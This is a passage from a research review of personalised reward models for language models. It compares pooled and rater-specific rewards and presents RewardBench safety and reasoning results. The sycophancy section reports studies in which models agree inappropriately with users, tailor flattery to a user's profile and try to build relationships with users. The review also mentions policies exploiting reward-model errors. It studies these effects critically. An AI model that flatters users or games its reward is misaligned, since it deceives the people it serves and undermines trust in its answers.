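Both ways of using rater identity did worse than ignoring it when there were few labels. With more labels, Personalized RLHF outperformed the pooled reward, but the separate models never gained a clear advantage. But on PersonalLLM, separate models were already 6 points better than the pooled reward at 1,000 samples, because its simulated raters disagree consistently.

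Cai and colleagues, who developed Meta Reward Modeling, also warn about methods like their own. A reward model that learns only from a person's past feedback may overfit to those judgments and push the person's preferences toward extremes. A policy can also exploit errors in such a model more easily, because narrow feedback leaves more of them uncorrected. Cai and colleagues don't measure either effect.

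Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooling does more harm. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a pooled reward favours directness for everyone. With three independent splits like this, only 22% of people are in the majority on all three, so most users get something they didn't want. Gârbacea also notes that the raters in current datasets, unlike the users, are mostly educated, Western and English-speaking.

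The results for individual raters on PersonalLLM support part of this case. One of the eight simulated raters agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled reward predicted 35% of that rater's choices, worse than guessing, while a separate model predicted 71% and Personalized RLHF 57%. VPL scored the same as the pooled reward for all eight raters, as expected if it had stopped using its latent variable.

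Gârbacea claims that personalisation can help people with minority preferences without hurting anyone else. This held for Personalized RLHF, which predicted every rater's choices at least as well as the pooled reward did. But separate models lowered accuracy by 2 and 5 points for two of the eight raters.

But the outvoted rater in this experiment was a public reward model, and it may have disagreed with the other seven because its judgments were worse. Label accuracy can't distinguish an overlooked preference from a poor judgment, so the result shows that pooling overrides dissenters, but not that doing so is wrong. None of the five TL;DR raters was comparable to this dissenter. Gârbacea's argument is strong for questions of tone or detail, where users are the best judges of what suits them, but the dissenter's reward needs some other justification for questions of fact.

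Gârbacea's proposal allows for this by keeping universal safety constraints and letting only legitimate differences vary. It cites gains of 15–30% from personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark built from users' own histories. Those gains concern the part that varies and do not test whether the constraints would hold.

### Telling people what they already think

Conditioning on a rater could also tailor flattery to that person. A pooled reward model can learn that people like agreement with opinions stated in the prompt, but a rater-conditioned model can learn a rater's opinions and favour responses that agree with them even when the rater asks a neutral question. This counts as success in a test of how well the model predicts that rater's next label.

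Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that such a system only looks pluralistic. It expresses many views across its users, but each user hears only their own. Vishwarupe et al. want models to point out when a question is contested, and to change position in response to reasons, not because the user insists.

Experiments suggest that putting a user profile in the prompt can make models more likely to agree when they shouldn't, though the effect varies by model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) placed a profile directly before questions designed to test for this. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for relevant conversation without a profile. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that stored profiles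 often increase agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model is bad at building profiles.

Personalisation can also change the tone of an answer more than its content. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalisation made most of the nine models tested more emotionally supportive. When users described a moral conflict, it didn't systematically change whom the models blamed. When users asked for personal advice, it made the models less likely to accept the users' framing of the problem.

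None of these three studies used a learned rater embedding, so they are indirect evidence about rater-conditioned rewards. *PRISM-X* used one and found more flattery and more attempts to build a relationship with the user after preference training, but this happened with pooled labels as well as with personal embeddings. People reward these traits in short conversations, and a model can learn them without data on who gave each rating.

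### Safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues report that personalisation can lower performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax". They measured it with *RewardBench* (2024), a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A reward model's score is the share of prompts for which it gives the better response the higher reward. Dong and colleagues took an existing reward model that did well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset and tested it again:

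| Further training | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% | 58% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% | 97% | 62% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% | 47% |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
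| P-SOUPS, rater ID in the prompt | 70% | 54% | 74% | 39% |

The separate models' 20-point drop was in ordinary chat after training on P-SOUPS. Their safety score fell by at most 10 points and their reasoning score by at most 7. The pooled reward, which is not personalised, lost more than the separate models on every test and dataset, including 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning after training on P-SOUPS.

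The name "personalization tax" is misleading because most of the damage seems to come from further training on these labels. Pooling contradictory labels makes the damage worse. The pooled model may also have drifted further because it learned from several raters' labels instead of one rater's. Separate models trained on TL;DR's human labels lost nothing.

Dong and colleagues ran RewardBench on only three of the methods they trained: the pooled reward, the separate models, and the model with an ID in its prompt. They left out Personalized RLHF, the most accurate method and the only one with an explicit generic embedding. Testing it with only that embedding would have shown whether the part shared by all raters keeps more of the original model's safety and reasoning than a pooled reward does.

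RewardBench is also the only test in these five comparisons that measures agreement with a standard independent of the rater. Rezk and colleagues scored methods on recorded choices and on resemblance to what users had written, and Ma and colleagues scored them on users' stated needs. In *PRISM-X* and the study by Zhang, Liu and August, people said which responses they preferred. Fang and colleagues also used RewardBench, but their reward model keeps raters anonymous. The one comparison of the five that uses RewardBench tests two rater-conditioned methods, and it doesn't score a shared component separately in either.
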